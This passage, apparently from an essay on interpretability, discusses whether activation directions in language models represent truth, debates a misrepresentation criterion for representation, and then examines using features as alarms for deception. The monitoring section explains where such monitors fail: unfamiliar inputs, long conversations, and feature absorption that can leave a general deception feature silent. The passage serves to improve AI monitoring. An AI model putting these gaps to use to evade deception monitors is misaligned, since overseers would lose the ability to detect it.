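The chakra conversation is harder to classify. If the direction represents truth, the model now represents false claims as true. If it represents what the model's current character would accept, the readings may be accurate and the label "truth" was too narrow. The swings between the two sides of the argument favour the second interpretation. But Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer had appeared, and say that this leaves no straightforward way to verify that the activations influence what the model does. Both interpretations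 remain possible until someone finds out how later layers use the direction.

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. To test whether an activation actually misrepresents the property, researchers alter it so that suitable probes read the true value, while changing the information it carries about other properties as little as possible. If the model's output improves as expected, the original activation was a misrepresentation.

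Harding's example is a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, altering the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. If the model still rejects it, this explanation fails, at least for the altered activation.

The test can't find a misrepresentation in the random text, because there is no true weekday for a researcher to correct the reading to. That seems right. Harding also defines representation relative to a task, including a particular set of inputs, so whether a feature represents weekdays in legal documents may depend on whether we count those documents as part of the task. Harding allows that a model can misrepresent because its inputs have changed, without any malfunction, but notes that some theories of function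 would usually deny this. The same dispute arises over drift in a healthy ring.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would leave misrepresentation out of the criteria for representation. Yetman argues that accuracy or inaccuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure, which also depends on how the system uses the representation. For example, a driver who stays on the highways can rely on a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly, while someone who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will get lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, because any model that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value to a claim.

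Yetman's argument counts against the idea that misrepresentation always causes failure, but Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The faulty map of Toronto meets that requirement, since its side streets are wrong whether or not anyone drives down them. Even if the requirement adds nothing to the definition, it is useful in practice because researchers who follow it must say what would count as a wrong reading before they see how a feature behaves on unfamiliar text.

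### Monitoring a model by its features

Someone who uses a feature as an alarm, for example for deception, needs a third result besides "present" and "absent" for activations that are too unusual to read. Suppose the alarm goes off wrongly in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of unfamiliar ones. In a million harmless conversations, of which 2% are unfamiliar, it would produce 980 false alarms on the ordinary ones and 1,000 on the unfamiliar ones. The overall false-alarm rate of about 0.2% would not show that about half of the false alarms came from a small group of inputs on which nobody had tested the label.

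Range checks would probably not have caught the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, since a false answer can give an ordinary "factual" reading. Inserting a few science questions during the conversation to test the probe would not have been enough either, because the probe did well on those while failing on the topic under discussion. The monitor has to include questions about that topic, with answers checked against an outside source. The model's own answers can't serve as that source, because they went wrong along with the probe.

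*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and conversations with many turns. A monitor tested only on single questions may therefore be least reliable hours into a conversation.

An inactive feature does not prove safety either. Sparse autoencoders are prone to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some cases from a general one because the two usually occur together. A general feature for deception might then stay inactive during a common kind of fraud that has its own feature. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduced absorption by randomly replacing tokens during training, which breaks up these pairings. The method also narrowed the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but labels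 still need to be tested on the inputs the monitor will see.
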